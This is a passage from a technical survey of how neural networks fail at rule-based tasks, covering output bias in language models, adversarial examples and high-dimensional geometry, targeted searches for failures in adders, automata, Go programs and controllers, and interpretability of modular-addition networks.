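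Class bias could also come from the starting weights, if random weights tend to produce functions that give nearly the same answer for every input. For example, a minimal network might multiply each of n input bits by a weight, add up the results and output 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. This network outputs 0 on every string exactly when all n weights are negative. If the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, this has probability 2^(−n), or 1 in 1,024 for ten bits. If coin flips instead decided the answer for each of the 1,023 ten-bit strings that contain a 1, the probability of answering 0 on all of them would be 2^(−1,023).

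Getting 1 on all of those strings requires all weights to be positive, which is just as likely as getting 0 on all of them. Random weights therefore favour lopsided functions without favouring a particular answer. This suggests training several copies of a network from different random weights, on data in which all answers are equally common. If the copies favour different answers, the starting weights are a likely cause, whereas if they all favour the same answer, that suggests the cause is the data or the readout. However, the argument concerns networks before training, and training could remove the effect. The argument also isn't needed to explain why Charton's base-211 network almost always answered 1, since 1 was the most common answer in its training data.

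### The pull of probable text

Language models first learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this biases them toward probable text even when a task has only one correct answer. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to decode sentences in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. It got 51% right when the decoded sentence was probable English and 13% when it was improbable. The encoded inputs were about equally improbable in both cases, so the difference came from the probability of the output. When GPT-4 reversed lists of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable outputs and 53% for improbable ones.

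McCoy and colleagues also predicted which wrong answers the model would give. They took ordinary sentences and replaced one word with a similar but unlikely one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 returned the more probable sentence, with "own", more often than the correct one. In another example, it counted 29 letters as 30, which is a much more common number in text. GPT-4 did far worse on a rarer cipher, with a shift of 10, and sometimes returned famous quotations that had almost no connection to the input. The inequality above predicts this, because the preference has more influence on the answer when the evidence is weak.

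Training models to reason step by step reduced the effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable, and it used more reasoning tokens on improbable outputs. These models are now old, so their results do not show how large the effect is in current models.

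In many collections of real-world numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a large collection of training text. They tested six language models on arithmetic and similar problems whose correct answers contained all ten digits equally often. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, while 8 and 9 appeared too rarely. The skew was much stronger in the first wrong digit of each incorrect answer, which closely followed Benford's law.

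### A missing computation or a skewed choice

Class bias can mean that a network never learned part of the rule, or that it computed the right result and then gave a different answer. Raising the score of a neglected answer by a fixed amount can help distinguish these cases. If only the inputs for which that answer is correct switch to it, the network had already separated them from the rest, but if other inputs switch too, the scores don't distinguish them. Charton's training with equally common GCDs worked much like this test. When the base-10 network's answer for a GCD of 1 changed to 73 and then to 7, its answer for a GCD of 3 changed in the same way. The network had learned to test for factors of 2 and 5 but not for 3, so raising or lowering the scores of particular answers could not have separated the two GCDs.

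The scores may also lack information that exists elsewhere in the network, such as the histogram program's correct count of seven.

When a language model writes out its steps, an experimenter can compare them with the final answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time and then write the whole word. The probable words were ordinary ones such as "mariner", and the improbable ones were strings such as "xcbrouw". Each row of the table covers 100 words.

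| Words and shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable, shift of 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Improbable, shift of 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Probable, shift of 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Improbable, shift of 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 21 improbable words but still got 14 of the final answers wrong. It only had to join the letters, so these are clear cases of a correct computation followed by a biased choice of answer. The same bias could also hide mistakes by turning wrongly decoded letters into a real word, such as S, T, A, Z into STAY. This may be why GPT-4 gave the right answer for 34 of the 74 probable words with faulty steps. Accuracy on probable words therefore overstates how reliably the model decoded the letters.

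However, bias in choosing the final answer explains only a minority of the failures. Of the 92 wrong answers for improbable words with a shift of 4, 78 followed steps that contained an error. Prabhakar and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12, which they attribute to errors in the operations needed for each letter. Yet GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could apply the rule in another form.

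Shao and colleagues examined cases in which the digits 1, 3 and 6 were equally probable at an intermediate layer, and found that the probability of 1 rose fastest in later layers. They traced this preference mainly to a small set of units in the late feed-forward layers. Removing these units reduced the excess of small digits and corrected some of the wrong answers, which shows that the preference had caused those errors. The other wrong answers remained, so they must have had at least one other cause.

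## Searching for failures and what they show about robustness

A random test finds the errors that are common in the test distribution. To find rarer ones, researchers have to use knowledge of the task or the network to pick inputs that the network is likely to get wrong. Most work on such searches concerns image classifiers and their adversarial examples, which are images with a small change chosen to make the classifier answer wrongly. No procedure determines the correct label of the changed image, so researchers judge the answer by assuming that a barely visible change leaves the correct label the same.

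*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions of an adversarial example. The network's answer to a changed input may differ from its answer to the original, be wrong for the original, or be wrong for the changed input. These definitions nearly coincide for slightly altered images, but not for addition. If a network answers 999 to 555 + 444 and 1000 to 555 + 445, the second question is an adversarial example under the first two definitions, although both answers are right. Only the third definition is limited to mistakes. It is usable for rule-based tasks because a short program can compute the correct answer to the changed question and confirm that a failure is real.

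### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

If a rule is simple enough, one can also work out where the errors must lie. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*) does this for a rule about distance. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Its distance from the origin is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. In the data this distance is always either 1 or 1.3, and every direction is equally likely, so the points lie on two concentric spheres. The network has to classify each point by the sphere it is on.

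Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, so its error rate on each is below 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. They then searched for errors by moving a random point in small steps that raised the network's loss. After each step, they put the point back on its sphere so that it remained a valid input with the same correct answer.

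On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the error the search found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search does not always find the nearest error, so the average distance to the nearest error may be smaller. In similar experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, which does not prove that there were none.

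### How errors can be both rare and close

On a sphere in three dimensions, errors this rare could be far from most points. If a network were wrong on one millionth of a sphere of radius 1, all its errors could lie in one tiny spot, and a random point on the sphere would be about 1.33 away from that spot on average.

In 500 dimensions this is impossible. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size, and each coordinate follows a nearly normal distribution with that standard deviation. Suppose the network is wrong wherever the first coordinate exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, or about 0.21. This region is a cap around one pole of the sphere and contains one millionth of all points. But a typical point has a first coordinate near 0, so it is only about 0.21 away from the cap.

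An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how compact a region of given size can be, states that no other error region of this size is further from the other points on average. If μ is the error rate on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The bound holds for any network or other classifier, whatever its design. For n = 500 it gives:

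| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.27 |

Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 thus requires an error rate 10,000 times lower. At 3 errors in 10 million, the bound is 0.22, not much above the 0.18 that Gilmer and colleagues measured. (If the network's true error rate is much lower than that, it falls further short of the bound.)

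They also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes and measured both quantities during training. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the largest possible for that error rate. This was true of a network with eight hidden layers and 29 million weights and of a much simpler one with a single hidden layer. On this task, then, close errors result from the error rate rather than from a badly shaped decision boundary, and moving them further away requires making fewer errors.

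### When the quadratic network is exact

The simpler network allows a complete analysis. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its output is a weighted sum of squares plus a constant. After a rotation of the coordinates, which changes no distances, it answers "outer" if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

and "inner" otherwise. Here z₁ to z₅₀₀ are the rotated coordinates, and the coefficients α₁ to α₅₀₀ depend on the weights.

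On the inner sphere, the squares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. Its maximum is the largest coefficient, reached where that coefficient's axis meets the sphere. The network therefore makes no errors on the inner sphere if and only if no coefficient is above 1. On the outer sphere, the squares add up to 1.3² = 1.69, so the smallest possible sum is 1.69 times the smallest coefficient. The network makes no errors there if and only if no coefficient is below 1/1.69, or about 0.59. It executes the rule exactly if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

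Training on 50 million examples, with new ones at every step, produced such a network. A network trained on a set of one million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were out of range. Gilmer and colleagues report 325 of 500 coefficients out of range and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in their text, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption. Both rates are too low for a random test to have found an error.

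A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the coefficients are 1.3 and the other half 0.3, so all 500 are out of range. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of axes. Its sum is close to 0.8, so the network classifies it correctly. The sum exceeds 1 only if the first group's share rises above 70%, which happens for fewer than one in ten billion random points. Yet moving a typical point by about 0.21 is enough to raise the share that far.

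Error rates can also differ greatly between the two spheres. In one experiment with 2,000 dimensions, the quadratic network had only 1,000 hidden units, half as many as an exact solution needs. At least 1,000 of its coefficients were therefore 0, so at least half of the directions had no effect on its output. A point on the outer sphere that lies entirely in those directions gets a sum of 0, and the network classifies it as "inner". Gilmer and colleagues used the coefficients to estimate error rates of 10⁻⁹ on the outer sphere and 10⁻²¹ on the inner one. The network therefore has an extreme bias towards "inner", but errors this rare would not show up in a confusion table.

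Training can move a network away from exact weights even when it starts with them. Gilmer and colleagues started a network with all coefficients in the allowed range and continued the usual training. The average loss on test data fell, but after 1,000 steps their search found errors again. Training can push coefficients out of the allowed range while making the network more confident on typical points. György and colleagues argue for a worst-case objective because of this conflict.

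### Whether the geometry applies to other data

The bound relies on data that spread evenly in all 500 directions, which real images do not. Gilmer and colleagues examined MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that vary mostly along about 100 of 784 directions. By cutting across the direction in which the images vary most, they constructed a region that contained 1% of the images but was 6.59 away from the average image. An ordinary network that was wrong on 0.7% of images had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A network trained on adversarial examples was wrong on 1.4%, but its errors were at an average distance of about 5.0. Errors on these images can therefore move further away without becoming rarer.

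Many rules take discrete inputs, where distance is the number of symbols that must change to turn one input into another. If a network is wrong on one in a million 500-bit strings, its errors could all be strings with more than about 303 ones. A typical string has 250, so it is about 53 flips away from an error, and a theorem by Harper implies that no other set of errors of this size is further away on average. But 53 flips change a tenth of the input, which is not a small disturbance, and for parity each flip also changes the correct answer. We can therefore infer little from this geometry about whether an adder or a parity network will fail on a question that looks similar to one it got right.

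For images, later studies disagree about how much the geometry explains. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the geometry to noisy copies of a single image. Random noise, unlike natural images, spreads evenly in all directions. If noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value causes errors with probability μ, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error is at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) from the clean image. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the noisy images themselves are about 5.5 from the clean one.

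Ford and colleagues found that several networks roughly followed this formula. In one example from a network for larger photographs, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. This is good evidence that adversarial examples need no strange explanation once a network makes errors in noise. It does not explain why networks make those errors.

The evidence against a purely geometric explanation comes from estimates of how robust a classifier could be. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, looked for error regions that stay small even after adding all the points near them. For CIFAR-10, they estimated that the geometry would still allow an imperfect classifier to be right on more than 93% of images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.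 The best earlier estimate was about 82%. Actual classifiers did much worse, and the distribution of the images alone can't explain the gap. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had reached a similar conclusion with a less precise method.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If all classes occupy such regions and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. The two spheres meet this condition, since each is a surface with no volume and they are 0.3 apart. This is consistent with the bound from Gilmer and colleagues, which applies only to classifiers that make errors.

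*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a robust method for the spheres that works without learning the formula for distance. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. If we link every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above √2, the inner points link to each other and the outer points remain isolated. A small change to a point does not alter its links.

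Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the role of dimension by training 192 networks on the same photographs at different resolutions. They estimated that each class of images occupies a volume that shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises, so the theorems that predict unavoidable adversarial examples do not apply. Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel value that fooled the most robust network on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 in one collection and more than 20 in another. The number of pixel values rose 39-fold, and on spheres the corresponding quantity would fall by the same factor at a constant error rate. The measured effect is therefore in the predicted direction but smaller, and they leave open whether it comes from the data or from the design of the networks.

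*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) supports the geometric explanation by deriving adversarial examples for untrained networks with random weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

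### Why random changes rarely find these errors

Changing inputs at random is a poor way to find nearby errors, as Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) show in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of the test images. They then changed each of those images at random 2,000 times, by up to twice the length of the smallest adversarial change they had found. These random changes caused errors on fewer than 0.2% of the images. With changes up to ten times as long, the share was 41%.

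A random change to an input mostly moves it parallel to the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat and the image has 3,072 values, a random change twice as long as the distance to the boundary typically covers only about 1/28 of that distance. Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of crossing such a boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. Searches therefore need guidance, which for images usually comes from the slope of the loss. For rules, it can also come from knowledge of which inputs are hard, a simpler model of the network, or the network's weights.

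### Long carries and leading zeros

The Neural GPU was an early network for learning algorithms. It repeats the same small set of operations more times for longer inputs, so one set of weights can handle numbers of any length. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) reported that it learned binary multiplication and generalized perfectly to numbers of about 2,000 bits, the longest the implementation could test.

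Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, looked for inputs on which the model fails. Their addition networks got every digit right on more than 99% of random 100-digit sums, although the training numbers had only 20 digits. But the networks failed on long carry cascades, in which a carry runs through many columns whose digits sum to 9. A cascade through at least eight such columns occurs in about 4 of every 10 million random 100-digit sums, so a random test would almost never include one.

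To see whether some networks had learned the general rule, Price and colleagues trained the same decimal adder from 1,121 random seeds. For each, they measured how long a carry had to be before the network got more than half of the sums with carries that long wrong. For 94% of the networks, the limit was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. Extrapolating from these figures, they estimated that finding a network that could carry over 1,000 digits would take about 200 million training runs.

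Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of the training numbers. The networks then usually handled 20-digit carries but not 30-digit ones. They had apparently learned to pass carries only a limited distance, and the limit was similar for most random seeds.

A multiplication network that was nearly always right on random 100-digit numbers answered 2 × 2 correctly, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Its answer had a string of nonzero digits in the middle, where there should have been only zeros. Another network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. Networks with different seeds failed on different pairs, so Price and colleagues suggest that averaging several networks would remove these errors. Averaging would not help with long carries, because all the networks failed on them.

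The padded products also show that people's sense of which inputs are difficult can be misleading. Leading zeros make a product easier for a person or an ordinary program. But a random 100-digit number almost never begins with 99 zeros, so the network had no training on such inputs. Testers who look only for inputs they find hard themselves would miss this failure.

### Comparing a network with an automaton

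Another way to guide a search is to build a simpler model of the network and look for places where the two differ. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. It uses L*, an algorithm that constructs a finite automaton from answers to questions about whether a particular string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, L* needs a string that the automaton misclassifies.

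Weiss and colleagues used the network to answer the first kind of question. To answer the second, they divided the network's internal states into a few regions and treated each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. When the two automata classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. If the network's output showed that the proposed automaton was wrong, L* improved it. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse, and the researchers split one of them. The procedure concentrates on strings where at least one of the two automata must be wrong.

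The procedure found errors in networks with perfect test scores. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the procedure found that it also accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample for L* in 400 seconds. Another network, trained to check whether brackets balance, had perfect accuracy on about 44,600 training strings. L* first produced an automaton for shallow nesting, then extended it one level at a time. At one of the deepest levels, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

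Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. Weiss and colleagues also applied the method to networks trained on seven small benchmark languages, and each time it returned exactly the intended automaton in under two seconds. But one of these networks was right on only 99.94% of the strings in its development set, so it made mistakes that its extracted automaton did not reproduce. As Weiss and colleagues point out, extracting the intended automaton does not guarantee that the network always agrees with it.

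### The same problems from a different generator

Besides looking for single inputs that cause failures, a search can change the distribution from which the test problems come. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each problem lists facts about a person and some if-then rules, and BERT must decide whether a further statement follows. For example, "Alice is happy" and "if happy, kind" together imply that Alice is kind. The problems involve 5 to 30 adjectives and need up to six such steps.

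BERT can represent the rule. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer carries out one step of deduction. This network solved every problem of up to ten steps. They then trained BERT on problems from two generators. One picks facts and rules at random and computes which statements follow. The other first sets which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both generators can produce every problem in the domain, but with different probabilities.

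The table gives accuracy in percent by number of steps. The test problems in the last row come from a variant of the second generator that offers more ways to prove a statement.

| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
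| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Answers first, variant | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Guessing would give about 50%, so some of these scores are close to chance. Training on both generators did not improve accuracy on problems from the third, although the network correctly answered 95.6% of six-step problems from the mixture it had trained on.

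Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to a shortcut, which was to guess the answer from the number of if-then rules in the problem. The more rules a problem contains, the more likely it is that a given statement follows. The answer was "true" for 93% of the first generator's problems with 80 rules. They created a balanced version of the data in which the number of rules (up to 80) no longer predicted the answer. The original network's accuracy on six-step problems dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced data, so it had been using the shortcut. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step problems from the other generator, compared with 57.3% for the original network.

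Balancing cannot remove all such shortcuts. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the number of rules will help to predict the answer in almost any collection of problems. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also help. Zhang and colleagues would have had to generate at least 56 times as many problems to balance just one combination of values of these three features. Training on written-out derivations, as György and colleagues did, has since worked better.

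### Proofs about aircraft and pendulum controllers

Formal verification can determine whether any input in a region leads to a failure. Its best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The system's designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, engineers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table, which serves as the rule the networks should follow.

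*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver for such networks. Each hidden unit either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. If we fix which units do which, the network is a linear function that is easy to check. The solver works through these cases, skipping those it can rule out together, until it finds a counterexample or has covered them all. It proved some safety properties and found counterexamples to others. For example, it proved that most of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within a certain range. However, a network could satisfy every property on the list and still differ from the table in many entries.

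Jia and Rinard proposed a simpler check in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021). They round the network's few inputs to a fixed grid before the network receives them, which makes the number of possible inputs finite. A tester can then verify the network by running all of them, although the rounding makes the inputs slightly coarser.

A controller that is safe in each situation may still fail over time, because each action changes the next input. Cyranka, Church and Lessard, in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, studied controllers that swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. There is no table of correct actions to check these controllers against, but it is clear when one has failed to raise the pendulum. They searched for starting positions with very low scores, then proved that the resulting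 motions exist, using arithmetic that tracks every rounding error. Controllers with high average scores still had many starting positions from which the pendulum stayed out of control for a long time. In some cases it repeated the same motion forever.

Cyranka and colleagues also replaced the networks with short formulas, which are easier to read and check and scored about as well on average. But the formulas had more of these failures than the networks, so being readable does not make a formula more reliable.

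### Circular groups in Go

In the board game Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Ordinary code enforces this rule in Go programs, so they never make an illegal capture. But a neural network estimates which groups will survive, and its estimate can be wrong even when the rules already determine the outcome.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not good at Go in general. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. The same strategy worked against other leading Go programs, and human experts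 learned to win with it without computer help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They examined a version of KataGo trained on hand-made positions with circular groups, trained another through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and built a third program around a transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the circular one. The extra training had taught the programs to handle particular circular positions but not circular groups in general, much as the Neural GPU adders learned carries of 20 digits but not 30.

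## Reading the weights of small networks to explain their errors

Searching for counterexamples does not explain the errors it finds, and finding none leaves open whether a network is exact. Researchers can more easily explain a small network's errors and determine whether it is exact if they can work out from its weights how it computes its answers. The best-studied case is modular addition.

### Exact sums from approximate angles

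Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. Its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. From the weights and internal values, they worked out the method that the network had learned:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine.
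2. It combines the sines and cosines of a and b into those of a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and adds up the results for several frequencies. The sum is the score for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the correct answer is 37. Since 150 − 37 = 113, the angle at frequency k is k full turns, so every frequency contributes 1. The method therefore needs no separate step for subtracting 113.

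The network carries out these steps only roughly. The formula in step 3, with five frequencies, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the formula's values, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% was mostly noise. Ablation (removing or overwriting part of a network to see what that part contributes) supported this. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, but removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

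Despite the noise, the network answers every pair correctly. A low average loss usually can't rule out errors, but it can here because the domain is small. If the network gets a pair wrong, it has given the correct answer a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.69. A single mistake among the roughly 8,900 test pairs would therefore make the average loss at least 0.69/8,900, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The measured loss is over 300 times lower. The network was also right on all its training pairs, so it executes the rule exactly on the whole domain.

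### How several frequencies widen the margin

The correct answer gets the highest score if the noise in each score is less than half the margin. With a single frequency of 1, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the neighbours of the correct one. They score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985 and the correct answer scores 1, so the margin is only 0.0015. Changing the frequency doesn't increase the margin, because 113 is prime and a different frequency only rearranges the numbers around the circle, leaving a wrong answer on either side of the correct one.

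Several frequencies together do help, because each one puts different numbers next to the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is off by 8 is almost indistinguishable from the correct one, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer lies almost opposite the correct one, because 35 × 8 = 280 is two full turns and 54 further steps. The table shows what each frequency contributes to the score of an answer, assuming that all five have equal weight. (The totals use unrounded values.)

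| Answer is off by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are those off by 16. They score 2.59 and the correct answer scores 5, so the margin is 2.41. This is about 1,600 times the margin of a single frequency, and each score could be off by 1.2 without changing the answer. If the noise became too large, the most likely mistakes of such a network would be off by 16 rather than by 1, even though its method is a numerical approximation.

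McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network adds up m cosines whose frequencies are chosen at random, and the modulus is n. With probability at least ρ, the margin is greater than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 95%, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of n = 113 and guarantee a margin above 0.6. For a modulus of one million, 14 are enough. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, as did the number of frequencies in the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained. Solutions with a single frequency also occurred, but only rarely and with unusual training settings.

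### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can use the same circles in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method described above the "clock" because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. With modulus 59, they found that a transformer trained with ordinary attention used the clock, while one with fixed attention used a method they call the "pizza". The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the difference is that a clock has to multiply parts of the two inputs, while a pizza first just adds them.

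The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. If the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. In the formula for the scores, this appears as an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

For example, the numbers 0 and 26 are almost opposite each other on the circle at frequency 17, one of the three main frequencies in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network. The extra factor there is 0.03, so that frequency contributes almost nothing. At the other two main frequencies, 3 and 44, the factors are 0.53 and 0.34, which leaves a usable signal.

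Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the network's representation of the numbers to a single circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it was 91.4%. Using a single circle therefore leads to systematic errors, and the network corrects most of them by combining circles that give errors on different pairs. The clock network, also with three circles, was right on every pair.

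McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza methods are both versions of a more general algorithm resembling the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem implies that a whole number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10. In their account, the hidden units for each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the correct answer. They call the algorithm approximate because these sets, unlike those given by exact remainders, have no sharp boundaries. Their networks, with one to four layers, fitted this description for a wide range of moduli and training settings. The difference between the two methods still matters for explaining errors, because only the pizza method makes particular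 pairs of inputs prone to error.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that some wrong answers can also be more likely than others. They studied two-layer networks with 512 hidden units and modulus 23, which use all 11 possible frequencies. Each unit produces the required cosine plus other terms that depend on how far its wave is shifted. The shifts are spread evenly across the units, so most of these terms cancel when the network sums the units. For an idealised network with squaring units, He and colleagues proved that two false peaks remain in the scores, at twice the first number and twice the second. For 3 + 9 with modulus 23, the scores are proportional to 10.5 for the correct answer 12, 4.75 for 6 and 18, and −1 for everything else. If noise overcame the margin in such a network, 6 and 18 would be the most likely wrong answers.

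They also showed how much distortion the margin can absorb. After training, they replaced the function that the hidden units apply to their inputs, which outputs 0 for negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged, with the eighth power. The loss rose from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.05, but every answer stayed correct. (The network had trained on all 529 pairs, so this says nothing about generalization.)

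The general account still holds. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses it to compare networks with modulus 31 and finds that they rely on a small set of frequencies but differ in how widely they spread that reliance.

### Why a one-layer adder loses carries

Ordinary addition is harder in one respect, because a carry in the units column can change every digit of the answer. The one-layer network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* also has to write the leftmost digit first. Its three attention heads each handle a different column. To compute the thousands digit of the answer, for example:

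- one head adds the two thousands digits and drops any carry;
- another determines whether the hundreds digits produce a carry, sum to 9 or do neither;
- the last determines whether the tens digits produce a carry.

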